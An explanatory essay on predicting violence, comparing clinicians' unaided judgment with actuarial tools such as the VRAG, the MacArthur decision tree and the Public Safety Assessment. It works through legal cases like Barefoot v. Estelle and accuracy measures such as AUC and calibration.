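# Judging whether a person is dangerous: clinical understanding and statistical prediction

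## The question and the terms it needs

Violence risk assessment means estimating how likely a particular person is to hurt someone else. In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) list decisions that depend on such estimates, including whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, whether a hospital may hold a patient against their will, and whether an adolescent goes before an adult court. Underestimating the risk can leave someone exposed to attack, while overestimating it can deprive a harmless person of their liberty. Companies that run AI chatbots now face a similar judgment when a user writes about killing someone and staff must decide whether to tell the police. Since the 1950s, psychologists have argued over whether it is better for a trained person to study the case and form a view or for a formula to add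 up a few facts.

An invented prisoner, aged 23, is halfway through a four-year maximum sentence for breaking a stranger's jaw outside a bar. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a system in Pennsylvania in which people with maximum terms of two years or more come up for parole at the halfway mark, so he would have been due for a decision there. His file shows a conviction for assault at 17. Eight months ago he told a cellmate that he would "sort out" his former girlfriend's new partner when he got home. In an interview with a psychologist he was polite and said the remark was just talk, but he flushed with anger when the new partner's name came up. An uncle has offered him a job.

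The psychologist might reason that the anger matters more than the denial, that the job will help a little, and that on balance the man is high risk. A colleague might give the job more weight and call the risk moderate. Neither could write down the rule they used to reach their conclusion. This is unaided judgment, in which the assessor chooses, weighs and combines the information in their head, with no fixed list or rule. Older texts call it clinical judgment, though judges and parole board members do it too.

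A clerk could instead fill in a scoring sheet. Say it gives two points for being under 25, two for a violent conviction before 18 and one for a threat made in custody, and takes one off for a job offer. The prisoner scores four. According to a table at the foot of the sheet, 30% of earlier prisoners who scored four were arrested for violence within two years. This is mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the information, so the same inputs always give the same output. It is also actuarial, because the 30% comes from a count of past cases. A rule that refused parole to anyone who had ever made a threat would be mechanical but not actuarial.

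Real instruments can be almost as simple as this sheet. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparison of the two methods back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable in the opinion of experts.

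### Collecting information and combining it

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the argument its lasting form in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which also reviewed about 20 studies comparing the two methods. Meehl separated two tasks that people tend to confuse. Someone has to collect information about the person, and someone or something has to combine it into a prediction. He used "clinical" and "statistical" to describe only the second task.

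The separation matters because the same kind of information can be combined by judgment or by formula. A psychologist can look over a set of personality test scores and form an impression, or put the same scores into an equation. A team can discuss a life history in a case conference, or a researcher can code it into a table, as Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck did to predict delinquency. Grove and Meehl also allow a formula to include a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient was "withdrawn". They give the example of a scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. One of its 30 items was a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an oral or an anal character, a highly impressionistic judgment that was added to the total like any other item.

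The psychologist who interviewed the prisoner can contribute to the scoring sheet by rating his anger from 0 to 2 and giving the number to the clerk. The dispute begins if she then sees the clerk's total and says that her overall impression is a better guide. When the two conflict, the board can't follow both, because it has to either release him or keep him.

The dispute is mainly about how to combine information, but it is partly about what information is available. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write a formula's prediction as *f*(*X*) and a judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). *X* is recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. *U* is what the judge can see but the data do not contain, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo. *ε* is noise, such as the judge's tiredness or a manner in court that has little to do with future crime. A human assessor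 may therefore gain from *U*, lose from *ε*, and use *X* better or worse than the formula does. Researchers can shrink *U* by recording more, and Grove and Meehl point out that a coder can turn anything a document can hold into an input. But somebody has to think of recording it first, and no list covers everything that could turn up in a file.

Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, divide the process further, into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them, and producing the final estimate. Unaided judgment leaves all four to the assessor. An actuarial instrument fixes all four, scoring listed facts and using a fixed table to convert the total into a risk level or rate. In structured professional judgment, the assessor must rate a fixed list of risk factors, usually by written criteria, but has discretion over the final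 risk level. Some tools fix the first three steps and then allow a professional to review the result. If the professional departs from the formula's result in a particular case, the departure is called an override.

Meehl's question was also narrower than people often assume. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) spells out its conditions. The prediction must have a short list of possible answers, such as "will reoffend" and "will not". The clinician and the formula must work from the same machine-readable information, and they are judged by their average score over many cases. Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what went wrong between the prisoner and his former girlfriend.

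### What understanding a person could mean

Critics usually complain that the clerk does not understand the prisoner. "Understanding" here covers at least three different abilities, and we can infer little about the others from evidence for one.

One is the ability to read a person's reasons and intentions. The psychologist wants to know whether the remark to the cellmate was a plan or a boast, what the prisoner thinks he would gain by an attack, and whether he still wants it. Grove and Meehl describe the inference, which goes back to Aristotle: someone who wants a goal, and believes that an action will bring it about, tends to take that action. They add that this is a generalisation about how people behave, so even the most personal reading of a man's motives depends on it. The hard part is finding out what the prisoner wants and believes from an interview in which he has every reason to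 please.

Another is knowledge of what causes the person's violence. The causes can differ from his reasons, and he may not know them himself. For example, he may fight only when he drinks, whatever the quarrel is about. A scoring sheet can be used without this knowledge. Skeem and Monahan define a risk factor as something that goes along with the outcome and comes before it, whether or not it produces the outcome. They call it a cause only if there is evidence that violence falls when treatment changes the factor. The psychologist Gordon Allport, in a passage from 1942 that Recht reprints, thought that if we knew all the causes in a delinquent's case, we could predict his behavior perfectly, barring accidents. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who predicts from causes must have a fairly complete and well-supported theory, access to the variables in it, and instruments that measure them accurately.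 They thought no social science had any of these. Structured professional judgment still requires a modest version of causal knowledge. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014), in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, describe a step called formulation, in which the assessor sets out how the risk factors combine to produce violence in this patient.

The remaining ability is to recognise that a case is unlike those the rule was built on. Suppose a stroke last month left the prisoner unable to walk or use his right arm. The sheet has no line for strokes, so he still scores four. Meehl called a rare, decisive fact of this kind a broken-leg case. Spotting one requires knowing which facts the sheet scores and what sort of prisoners its table came from, and even a gifted interviewer might miss it without that knowledge. A clerk who knew the sheet could spot it without any insight into the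 prisoner's motives or the roots of his temper.

Some clinicians object to comparing clinical and statistical prediction because they aim to understand people, not to predict what they will do. Grove and Meehl call this argument immoral, because the public is paying for a decision and whether understanding improves decisions is a matter for evidence. That seems right when a board has to answer a yes-or-no question. It is less obviously right when the assessor's real job is to lower the risk, since a treatment plan has to target something that can change, unlike a man's age at first conviction. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment means predicting that it will work. But that is a prediction about what happens if someone intervenes, and a table of past rearrests may not help with it.

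### Dangerousness, intent and risk

Dangerousness is a legal category, and a court or tribunal decides whether a person fits it. That finding can be a ground for committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court upheld laws that make it part of the test for confining "sexually violent predators". The court usually relies on somebody's estimate, although the word "dangerousness" suggests a fixed property, like the toxicity of a substance. Virginia's law on such offenders explicitly ties commitment to an estimate. According to Skeem and Monahan, it specifies the instrument the assessor must use and the score a person must reach before the commitment process can continue.

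Intent is a state of mind in which a person means to do a particular thing, perhaps to a particular victim. It can exist when an attack is very unlikely, as with a bedridden man who intends to kill his brother. Violence can also be quite likely without it. A man who gets into a fight most weekends will probably get into another, even if he doesn't currently intend to hit anyone.

Risk is the probability that a harmful event will occur. Roychowdhury and Adshead add that an assessor must consider the kind of harm, how severe it would be, how soon it might happen and how often. The label "high risk" doesn't specify any of these. A 30% chance of a punch within two years and a 2% chance of a killing within a week call for different responses, and neither is clearly the higher risk. Most studies deal with this by choosing one outcome and one period. The outcome is often an official record, such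 as a new arrest or conviction, which misses unreported violence and includes arrests of people who did nothing.

### How to score a prediction

Suppose 100 released prisoners are followed for a year, and an assessor or an instrument labelled 25 of them high risk beforehand. These numbers are invented.

| | Violent within the year | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 7 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 25 |
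| Labelled low risk | 3 (false negatives) | 72 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that commits the act in a given period, here 10 in 100. It depends on the group, the act and the period, so counting only serious injuries or following the men for five years would change it.

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of labels that turned out correct. Here it is 79%, which is less impressive than it sounds because calling all 100 men harmless would have been 90% accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn that where fewer than 5% reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

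Positive predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who then commit the act, here 7 of 25, or 28%. The other 18, who were not violent, are false positives. "False positive rate" normally means the share of non-violent people who were labelled high risk (18 of 90, or 20%), but many readers take it to mean the share of high-risk labels that were wrong (18 of 25, or 72%). Sensitivity is the share of violent people who were labelled high risk (7 of 10), and specificity is the share of non-violent people who were not (72 of 90).

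A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more common the evidence is among people who will commit the act than among those who will not. The high-risk label went to 70% of the violent men and 20% of the rest, so its likelihood ratio is 3.5. Multiplying the odds of violence before the label by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds in the whole group are 10 to 90, so the odds among men with the label are 35 to 90, or 7 to 18, as in the top row of the table.

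All these figures except the base rate depend on the cut-off between high and low risk. Many instruments produce a score or a probability, and someone then chooses the cut-off. A lower cut-off correctly classes more of the violent men as high risk, but also wrongly classes more of the others that way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as normative because it trades one kind of harm against another.

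The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require that choice because it depends only on the order in which a method ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent was scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 10 violent men and 90 others in the table form 900 such pairs. The violent man has the higher label in 504 pairs and the lower one in 54, and the two men have the same label in 342. Counting each tie as half gives 675 out of 900, an AUC of 0.75.

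The AUC depends only on the order in which people are ranked, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If an instrument is well calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk will go on to offend. An instrument that gave the men in the top row a 28% risk and those in the bottom row 4% would be perfectly calibrated for this group. If it gave them 60% and 9% instead, its AUC would still be 0.75, but a judge who relied on the 60% figure would badly overestimate the risk.

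## How accurately clinicians predict violence without a formula

### What an unaided assessment involves

A clinician who assesses someone without an instrument typically reads whatever records exist, interviews the person, perhaps phones a relative, and writes an opinion. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, writes that clinicians base this opinion on intuition, knowledge about the person, "gut instincts" and anything else they think may be relevant. Some cues are static, like an old conviction, and others are dynamic, meaning they can change, like heavy drinking or a current grudge.

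Research on how clinicians weigh these cues is sparse, according to Brown and Rakow's *Understanding Clinicians' Use of Cues When Assessing the Future Risk of Violence* (2016). Some evidence suggests that clinicians notice useful information but interpret it differently. The British magazine The Psychologist describes a study by Odeh, Zeiss and Huss in which individual clinicians predicted violence inaccurately, but the combined judgments of several clinicians were accurate. One would expect this if each clinician's judgment contained some real information and a lot of personal error, because personal errors tend to cancel out in an average.

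Clinicians also miss cues that seem obvious. In *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023) examined the records of 1,145 people whom early psychosis services had assessed in two English counties. Of the 103 people with a previous violent offence on record, 35% were violent within a year, compared with 11% of everyone assessed. Clinicians had noted a risk of violence for only about half of the 103.

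The consequences of a mistake can also affect a clinician's opinion. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes a 1974 editorial in an Albany, New York, newspaper, published after police linked two released patients to killings. It argued that hospital staff who could not recognise dangerous patients should not have jobs that required it. Keeping a harmless patient locked up is unlikely to draw such criticism. In interviews for *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening*, staff in two Swedish emergency units made a similar point about using a short checklist. One said that when they knew little about a patient, they rated the risk as high "just to be safe". That may be sensible on a ward where a high rating does the patient no harm, but it means that a clinician's "high risk" rating can be partly a precaution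 as well as a forecast.

### When courts freed patients held as dangerous

Researchers usually cannot check a prediction that leads to detention, because a patient on a locked ward has little chance to attack anyone outside it. This is called the problem of selective labels. A court ruling partly removed this obstacle in 1966. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in an institution for the criminally insane after his maximum sentence ran out, without a new hearing on whether he was still dangerous. The US Supreme Court held that this denied him equal protection of the law, and the state had to move 967 patients in a similar position to ordinary mental hospitals.

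These patients were reputed to be among the most dangerous in the state and had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. Monahan, in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, reports that the receiving hospitals set up secure wards and trained their staff in judo, but that these precautions proved largely unnecessary. Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza followed the patients for four and a half years. Only 20% assaulted anyone, in hospital or outside, even counting attacks that caused no injury. The hospitals sent just 24 of the 967 back to secure institutions. Steadman and another colleague also traced 121 patients who had moved into the community. Over an average of two and a half years, nine were convicted of a crime, and only one of the convictions was for a violent act.

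A 1971 ruling in *Dixon v. Pennsylvania* similarly led to the release of 438 patients. Thornberry and Jacoby found that 14% of them injured another person over the next four years.

So New York had confined about four people who assaulted nobody for each one who did, and Pennsylvania about six. This is strong evidence that the states were detaining far too many people if the aim was to prevent assaults, but weaker evidence about the skill of psychiatrists. All 967 Baxstrom patients had been labelled dangerous, so there was no group of supposedly safe patients to compare them with. The labels were also old. A man confined at 30 would have been 44 when the court ruled, and whoever first called him dangerous might no longer have thought so. The 121 patients in the community were also a favourable sample, because the ordinary hospitals had already decided to discharge them.

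Three other studies from the 1970s did compare people labelled dangerous with people labelled safe. In Massachusetts, Kozol and his co-workers assessed almost 600 offenders, most of them convicted of sex crimes. At least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each man, who also took a full set of psychological tests. The study at the Patuxent Institution in Maryland compared 286 patients whom a court freed against the staff's advice with 135 whose release the staff had recommended. In New York, Cocozza and Steadman followed defendants who were mentally unfit to stand trial. Two psychiatrists had examined each defendant specifically to decide whether he was dangerous.

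| | Labelled dangerous | Labelled safe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts offenders | 35% of 49 | 8% of 386 | Serious assault within five years |
| Patuxent patients | 39% to 46% | 7% | Any new offence within three years |
| New York defendants | 14% of 96 | 16% of 70 | Arrest for a violent crime within three years |

The New York psychiatrists did no better than chance. The defendants they called dangerous were slightly more likely than the others to assault someone during their first stay in hospital (42% against 36%), but slightly less likely to be rearrested for any crime after release (49% against 54%). Neither difference was statistically significant.

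### The one-in-three estimate

In 1974, Bruce Ennis and Thomas Litwack, two critics of psychiatric testimony, reviewed the existing evidence. As Viljoen and colleagues recount, they concluded that predictions of dangerousness were "usually wrong" and compared them to flipping coins in the courtroom. These are different claims, because predictions of dangerousness can be usually wrong and still be better than chance. Suppose 20 out of 100 patients will be violent, and a psychiatrist picks out 30 as dangerous. If 10 of the 30 turn out to be violent, the psychiatrist was wrong about two in three, but 30 patients picked at random would include only six violent ones on average.

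The field's most famous number comes from John Monahan's 1981 monograph, *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*. From the five studies then available, he concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence. He limited this conclusion to predictions covering several years, about people in institutions who had been violent before and had a diagnosis of mental illness. There was little evidence about anyone else. Sepejak, Menzies and colleagues noted in *Clinical Predictions of Dangerousness* that researchers had concentrated on hospitals for the criminally insane because professionals routinely had to give such opinions there. People who cited Monahan often left out the limits he had set, and tended to overlook that by the time he finished the monograph, he thought prediction might be possible and ethical in some circumstances.

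### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

Two years later, Monahan's number came up in a death penalty case before the U.S. Supreme Court, *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before he could be sentenced to death, the jury also had to find a probability that he would commit violent crimes and be a continuing threat to society. The prosecution called two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, who had neither examined Barefoot nor asked to.

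Instead, they answered questions about a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history. The man had two convictions for drug offences and two for unlawful possession of firearms, had a bad reputation in several towns, had escaped from a New Mexico jail, and had committed the murder. Holbrook diagnosed a "criminal sociopath" who would probably be violent again, even inside a prison. Grigson placed him "above ten" on a ten-point scale of sociopathy and put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". When the defence asked about research showing that such predictions were unreliable, Holbrook said he disagreed with it. Grigson said that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted it, and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The jury took an hour to return the answers that required a death sentence.

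The Association then told the Supreme Court the opposite. In its brief, it called the unreliability of long-term predictions an established fact within the profession and estimated that two out of three were wrong. It added that psychiatrists had no special skill at prediction, since a layperson with the relevant statistics could do at least as well. The Association's ethical rules also barred psychiatrists from giving a professional opinion on someone they had not examined.

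The Court upheld the sentence by six votes to three. Justice White, writing for the majority, started from an earlier case in which the Court had allowed Texas juries to predict dangerousness. He thought that if ordinary jurors could do this, it made little sense to bar psychiatrists from testifying about it. He also worried about how excluding their testimony would affect other decisions that depend on such predictions, such as committing a patient to hospital. Lawyers usually counter weak testimony with cross-examination and an opposing expert, and White did not believe that jurors would be unable to see its flaws. He pointed out that the Association did not say psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". Courts had long accepted expert answers to hypothetical questions, and the majority saw no constitutional reason to treat a death penalty case differently.

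White's faith in the adversary process fits poorly with what happened at the trial. The defence called no expert, and Texas law provided $500 for both investigation and expert testimony when a defendant could not pay. Justice Blackmun argued in dissent that jurors tend to accept a medical specialist's word. He also rejected the lower courts' point that predictions become much more accurate when someone has a pattern of repeated assaults. Barefoot had no such pattern, because all his earlier convictions were for nonviolent offences.

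Blackmun also made a mistake. He wrote that there was at most a one in three chance that Holbrook and Grigson were right about Barefoot. That estimate described how often predictions about a group of mentally ill people in institutions came true, so it could not give the probability that Barefoot himself would be violent. A better objection to Grigson is that no study came close to supporting his figure of 100%.

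Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls *Barefoot* the Supreme Court's most widely criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history. Texas prosecutors still used such testimony afterwards. Viljoen and colleagues describe *Coble v. Texas* (2011), in which a psychiatrist who had not met the defendant in 18 years relied on unaided judgment to call him high risk. The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the psychiatrists' association, urged the courts not to rely on such opinions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the death sentence stood.

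### Why "wrong two times out of three" misled people

Monahan's one in three is a positive predictive value, so it depends partly on how common violence is in the group. Mossman illustrates the problem with an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and for 10% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, 99% of the alarms will be false, even though the detector is good at telling armed passengers from unarmed ones.

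In the Massachusetts study, about 48 of the 435 released offenders, or 11%, committed a serious assault. The team had labelled 49 of the men dangerous, and 17 of those 49 went on to commit one. Choosing 49 men at random would have found about five. The label was roughly four times as common among the men who committed a serious assault as among the rest, a likelihood ratio that most people would consider useful.

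Mossman (1994), in *Assessing Predictions of Violence*, analyzed 58 data sets from 44 published studies, using methods that measure how well a predictor separates violent from nonviolent people, whatever the base rate. He concluded that clinicians did only modestly better than chance. In his later article, he calculated an AUC for each of four studies that Monahan had reviewed. The AUC was 0.48 for the New York study and 0.58 for one by Steadman, neither distinguishable from chance. It was 0.76 for the Massachusetts study and 0.82 for Patuxent. The average for the four was 0.67, compared with 0.72 for other studies with follow-ups of one to six months and 0.69 for those with follow-ups of three to seven days. These results give little support to the common view that clinicians can predict violence over a few days but not over several years.

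I would put less weight on the long-term average than on the other two.

The two high scores come from studies with serious flaws. Steadman points out that some of the Massachusetts men labelled dangerous spent about 13 months longer in the community than some of those labelled safe, and so had more time to offend. At Patuxent, the study counted any new offence, not just violent ones, and the patients staff considered safe kept receiving outpatient treatment. Mossman also had only one cut-off per study and had to assume the shape of the rest of the curve.

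### A study designed to test predictions

Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, avoided several of these problems. They recruited patients at the emergency department of a city psychiatric hospital, where 1,948 of the 2,452 people they approached agreed to take part. They then selected 357 patients whom clinicians had assessed as likely to be violent towards someone in the next six months, and matched each with a patient of similar age and the same sex, race and admission status who had not caused that concern.

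The matching made the test harder. Young men are more violent on average than older women, so without it a clinician could beat chance simply by predicting that young men would be violent. Comparing similar patients shows whether clinicians' judgments add anything to what age and sex already predict.

The researchers also looked harder for violence than earlier teams had. They checked official records and interviewed both the patients and someone who knew each patient's life well. They counted any incident in which the patient used physical force on somebody or made a threat with a weapon. By this measure, 53% of the patients who had caused concern were violent within six months, compared with 36% of the others. If the prediction is treated as a yes or no, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.59.

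The clinicians predicted violence better than chance overall but not among women, so a respectable average can hide failure in a large group of people. The high rate of violence in both groups also casts doubt on the older studies, because researchers who relied on arrest records must have counted some violent people as false positives. Gardner, Lidz and colleagues found in *Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses* that an actuarial procedure produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than clinicians did.

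### Were the early studies about predictions at all?

In 2001, Litwack, who had helped to popularise the comparison with coin flips, criticised the evidence behind it. According to Viljoen and colleagues, he objected that many of the early studies had treated administrative decisions, such as whether to release someone, as predictions. A psychiatrist who thinks a patient has a 10% chance of killing someone may well oppose his release. If nine out of ten such patients harm nobody, the psychiatrist's estimate was correct, but a researcher who reads "do not release" as "will be violent" will record nine errors.

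The objection works well against the Baxstrom and Dixon studies, where the main evidence that anyone had predicted violence was that the state had kept the patients locked up. It also applies to Patuxent, where the staff made recommendations about release. Mossman acknowledges that Monahan usually interpreted such recommendations as predictions, and Mossman's own recalculation does the same. The objection does not explain the New York result, because there the psychiatrists had to say whether each defendant was dangerous. But that study was small, and its margin of error allows for an AUC as high as about 0.58, close to what Lidz and colleagues' rates imply.

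A related complaint is that the patients who seemed most dangerous were never released, so researchers could only test the doubtful cases. This is plausible for Massachusetts and Patuxent, where judges chose whom to free against professional advice and presumably refused when the danger looked most obvious. If so, the clinicians' true record was better than the published one. The complaint is much weaker for the Baxstrom patients, because the ruling moved the whole group whether or not anyone thought a particular patient was safe. Even the patients who stayed in hospital could assault staff or other patients, and four out of five did not.

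These objections discredit much of the evidence that clinicians are very bad at predicting violence, without showing that they are good at it. Better studies have been slow to appear. Viljoen and colleagues examined 46 studies of unaided judgment that earlier reviews had relied on. Two-thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious weaknesses that created a high risk of bias.

In a more recent English study by Whiting and colleagues, clinicians noted a risk of violence in 167 of the 1,145 people they assessed. Within a year, 31% of those 167 were violent, compared with 8% of the people for whom they noted no risk. The 31% is close to Monahan's one in three, although only 11% of the whole group were violent. The clinicians also missed 79 of the 131 people who became violent, or 60%. The researchers took the judgments from written notes, so some of those misses may be cases where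 a clinician was worried about a patient but did not write it down.

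## How risk instruments turn facts into a risk estimate

Whiting and colleagues found that clinicians can overlook even a violent offence on record. Someone filling in a form is less likely to miss such a fact if the form has a line for it. Risk instruments differ in which facts they include, how much each one counts, and whether the final estimate comes from a table or a person's judgment.

### How researchers built the VRAG

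The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, is one of the actuarial instruments clinicians use most often. Its developers, who included Vernon Quinsey, Grant Harris and Marnie Rice, started with 618 violent offenders from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, 2014) describes the main steps.

The developers needed an outcome to predict, so they looked up what the men had done after release. Over an average of 6.8 years, 31% received a new charge or conviction for a violent offence. The developers then looked for facts about the men that correlated with new violence, and kept 12 items.

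They set the points for each item using a method that Joan Nuffield had developed for Canadian parole decisions. The method compares the reoffending rate among men with a given answer to the rate for the whole sample. It adds one point for roughly every five percentage points above the overall rate and subtracts one for every five below it. For example, a diagnosis of schizophrenia scores −3, which implies that about 16% of the men with that diagnosis reoffended, compared with 31% overall.

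The developers then added up each man's points, sorted the men into nine bands by total, and calculated the share in each band who had reoffended. An assessor scores a new person, finds his band, and takes the share who reoffended in that band as his risk.

Some of the weights look strange. On the State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG)* form, an offender whose victim died gets −2, while one whose victim was barely hurt gets +2. The scores differ because, among these 618 men, those who had killed reoffended less often than those who had done less harm, not because killing makes a man safer. The weight for schizophrenia comes from comparing patients who have the diagnosis with other violent offenders from the same hospital, so it doesn't show whether people with schizophrenia are more or less violent than the general public.

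### Scoring the prisoner

A psychologist could use the Tennessee form to score the prisoner who broke a stranger's jaw outside a bar. She would need a few more facts about him, so the table below includes invented ones.

| Item | The prisoner | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents to age 16 | No, they separated when he was nine | +3 |
| Trouble at elementary school | Minor | +2 |
| Signs of an alcohol problem (out of five) | Two: his father was an alcoholic, and he was drunk at the time of the attack | 0 |
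| Marital status | Never married or lived with a partner for six months | +1 |
| Earlier nonviolent offences | None | −2 |
| Earlier failure on bail, probation or parole | None | 0 |
| Age at the offence | 21 | +2 |
| Injury to the victim | Admitted to hospital | 0 |
| Female victim | No | +1 |
| Personality disorder | No | −2 |
| Schizophrenia | No | +1 |
| Psychopathy Checklist score | 18 out of 40 | 0 |
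| **Total** | | **+6** |

The Psychopathy Checklist is a clinician's rating of traits such as callousness and impulsiveness. A total of +6 puts the prisoner in the fifth band, where 35% of the men in the original sample reoffended.

This figure depends partly on the psychologist's judgment. If the psychologist decided that the prisoner's own drinking amounted to an alcohol problem, the prisoner would have three signs instead of two. That would add one point, move him into the sixth band and raise his estimated risk to 44%. A diagnosis of personality disorder would add five points. On the Tennessee form, assessors record a highest and a lowest score when their information conflicts, which partly allows for such judgments.

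The form has no item for most of what the psychologist noticed about him, including his threat to the cellmate, his flush of anger and his uncle's job offer. Even his conviction for assault at 17 has no item of its own, because the one on criminal history covers only nonviolent offences.

### Good ranking, wrong percentages

Rossegger and colleagues tested the VRAG on 206 men whom the Swiss canton of Zurich had released after violent or sexual offences. They copied the original study as closely as they could and followed every man for seven years.

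| VRAG score | Share of original sample | Reoffended, original sample | Reoffended, Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| −22 or lower | 1.8% | 0% | no men |
| −21 to −15 | 11.5% | 8% | 10% |
| −14 to −8 | 16.3% | 12% | 0% |
| −7 to −1 | 18.0% | 17% | 10% |
| 0 to +6 | 18.8% | 35% | 15% |
| +7 to +13 | 15.5% | 44% | 19% |
| +14 to +20 | 12.0% | 55% | 32% |
| +21 to +27 | 4.7% | 76% | 50% |
| +28 or higher | 1.5% | 100% | 43% |

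The instrument ranked the Swiss men fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but its percentages were much too high. In five of the nine bands, the published rate was above the range plausible given the Swiss results. A psychologist in Zurich who told a court that the prisoner had a 35% risk would have been giving a figure more than double the local rate for men with his score.

One reason is that only 18% of the Swiss men reoffended, compared with 31% of the Canadians. Almost two-thirds of the Swiss men had court-ordered therapy, which may have lowered their rate. Swiss criminal records also show a charge only while the investigation is open, so the researchers probably missed some charges that would have counted in Canada. A more basic problem is that the top band held only 1.5% of the original sample, or about nine men, so its 100% rate is weak evidence that any man in that band is certain to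 be violent.

Across the nine later studies that Rossegger and colleagues tabulate, including their own, the reoffending rate for men in the prisoner's band ranged from 6% to 42%. They recommend caution with the VRAG's percentages and ask what use the bands are if their rates are unreliable. The ranking is still useful to a probation office that can closely supervise only 20 of its 100 clients. But a court that has to decide whether someone's risk exceeds a legal threshold needs the percentage itself, which requires a table made from local cases.

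### The MacArthur study's tree

In the VRAG, the points for each answer don't depend on the other answers. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which studied psychiatric patients in three American cities, produced an instrument in which the importance of a fact can depend on the facts considered before it. In *Developing a clinically useful actuarial tool for assessing violence risk*, Monahan, Steadman and colleagues (2000) describe how they built it using data from 939 patients aged 18 to 40.

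They measured violence more thoroughly than the VRAG's developers had. They combined arrest and hospital records with interviews of each patient and of someone who knew the patient well, covering the 20 weeks after the patient left hospital. By this measure, 18.7% of the patients committed at least one violent act, defined as injuring someone, committing a sexual assault, or using or brandishing a weapon.

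A computer program then tested 106 possible risk factors and picked the one with the strongest statistical link to violence, the seriousness of a patient's earlier arrests. The program divided the patients by that factor and searched again within each group, so the second factor could differ between groups.

The researchers called a final group high risk if its rate of violence was more than twice the average for all patients (above about 37%), and low risk if it was less than half the average (below about 9%). They pooled the patients in the groups between these cut-offs and ran the program on them again. They repeated this once more, after which the program found no further high-risk or low-risk group of at least 50 people.

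A clinician using the tree first asks the patient about earlier arrests. If one was for a violent crime, the clinician asks whether the patient has recently had fantasies about being violent. Among patients who say yes, 53% became violent. If the patient says no, the clinician checks for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and among patients with that diagnosis, 7% became violent. The tree would be the wrong tool for the prisoner, because researchers built it from psychiatric patients who were not in the criminal justice system. But if a clinician did use it on him, his thoughts about his former girlfriend's new partner, which don't affect his VRAG score, could determine his risk group.

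The tree classified 51% of the patients as low risk, of whom 5% became violent, and 22% as high risk, of whom 45% became violent. It left the other 27% unclassified. This is more honest than forcing everyone into one of two groups, though a hospital still has to decide what to do with the unclassified patients.

The tree's AUC was 0.80, higher than the VRAG's in Zurich. But Monahan and colleagues calculated it on the same patients they had used to build the tree. They also drew 1,000 random samples from those patients to estimate how much each group's rate might vary, but this didn't test the tree on new people.

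The project's researchers later tested an expanded version on 157 new patients. It combined ten trees that started from different factors because, according to *The Classification of Violence Risk*, the factor at the top of a tree affects everyone's result. In the original data, 1% of the patients it rated low risk and 64% of those it rated high risk had been violent. Among the new patients, the rates were 9% and 35%. The high-risk rate rose to 49% when the researchers broadened their definition of violence after seeing the results. The instrument still separated safer patients from more dangerous ones, but by much less than the original data had suggested.

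### Nine facts from court records

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, helps judges in New Jersey and many other American jurisdictions decide whether to release a defendant before trial. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers built it from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions, a sample more than 2,000 times the size of the VRAG's.

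Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) lists the nine factors: the defendant's age at arrest; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was pending; earlier convictions for misdemeanours; earlier convictions for felonies; earlier convictions for violent offences; missed court dates in the past two years; missed court dates before that; and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The list does not include race, gender, employment history or home address (Fox Business, *Judging by algorithm*).

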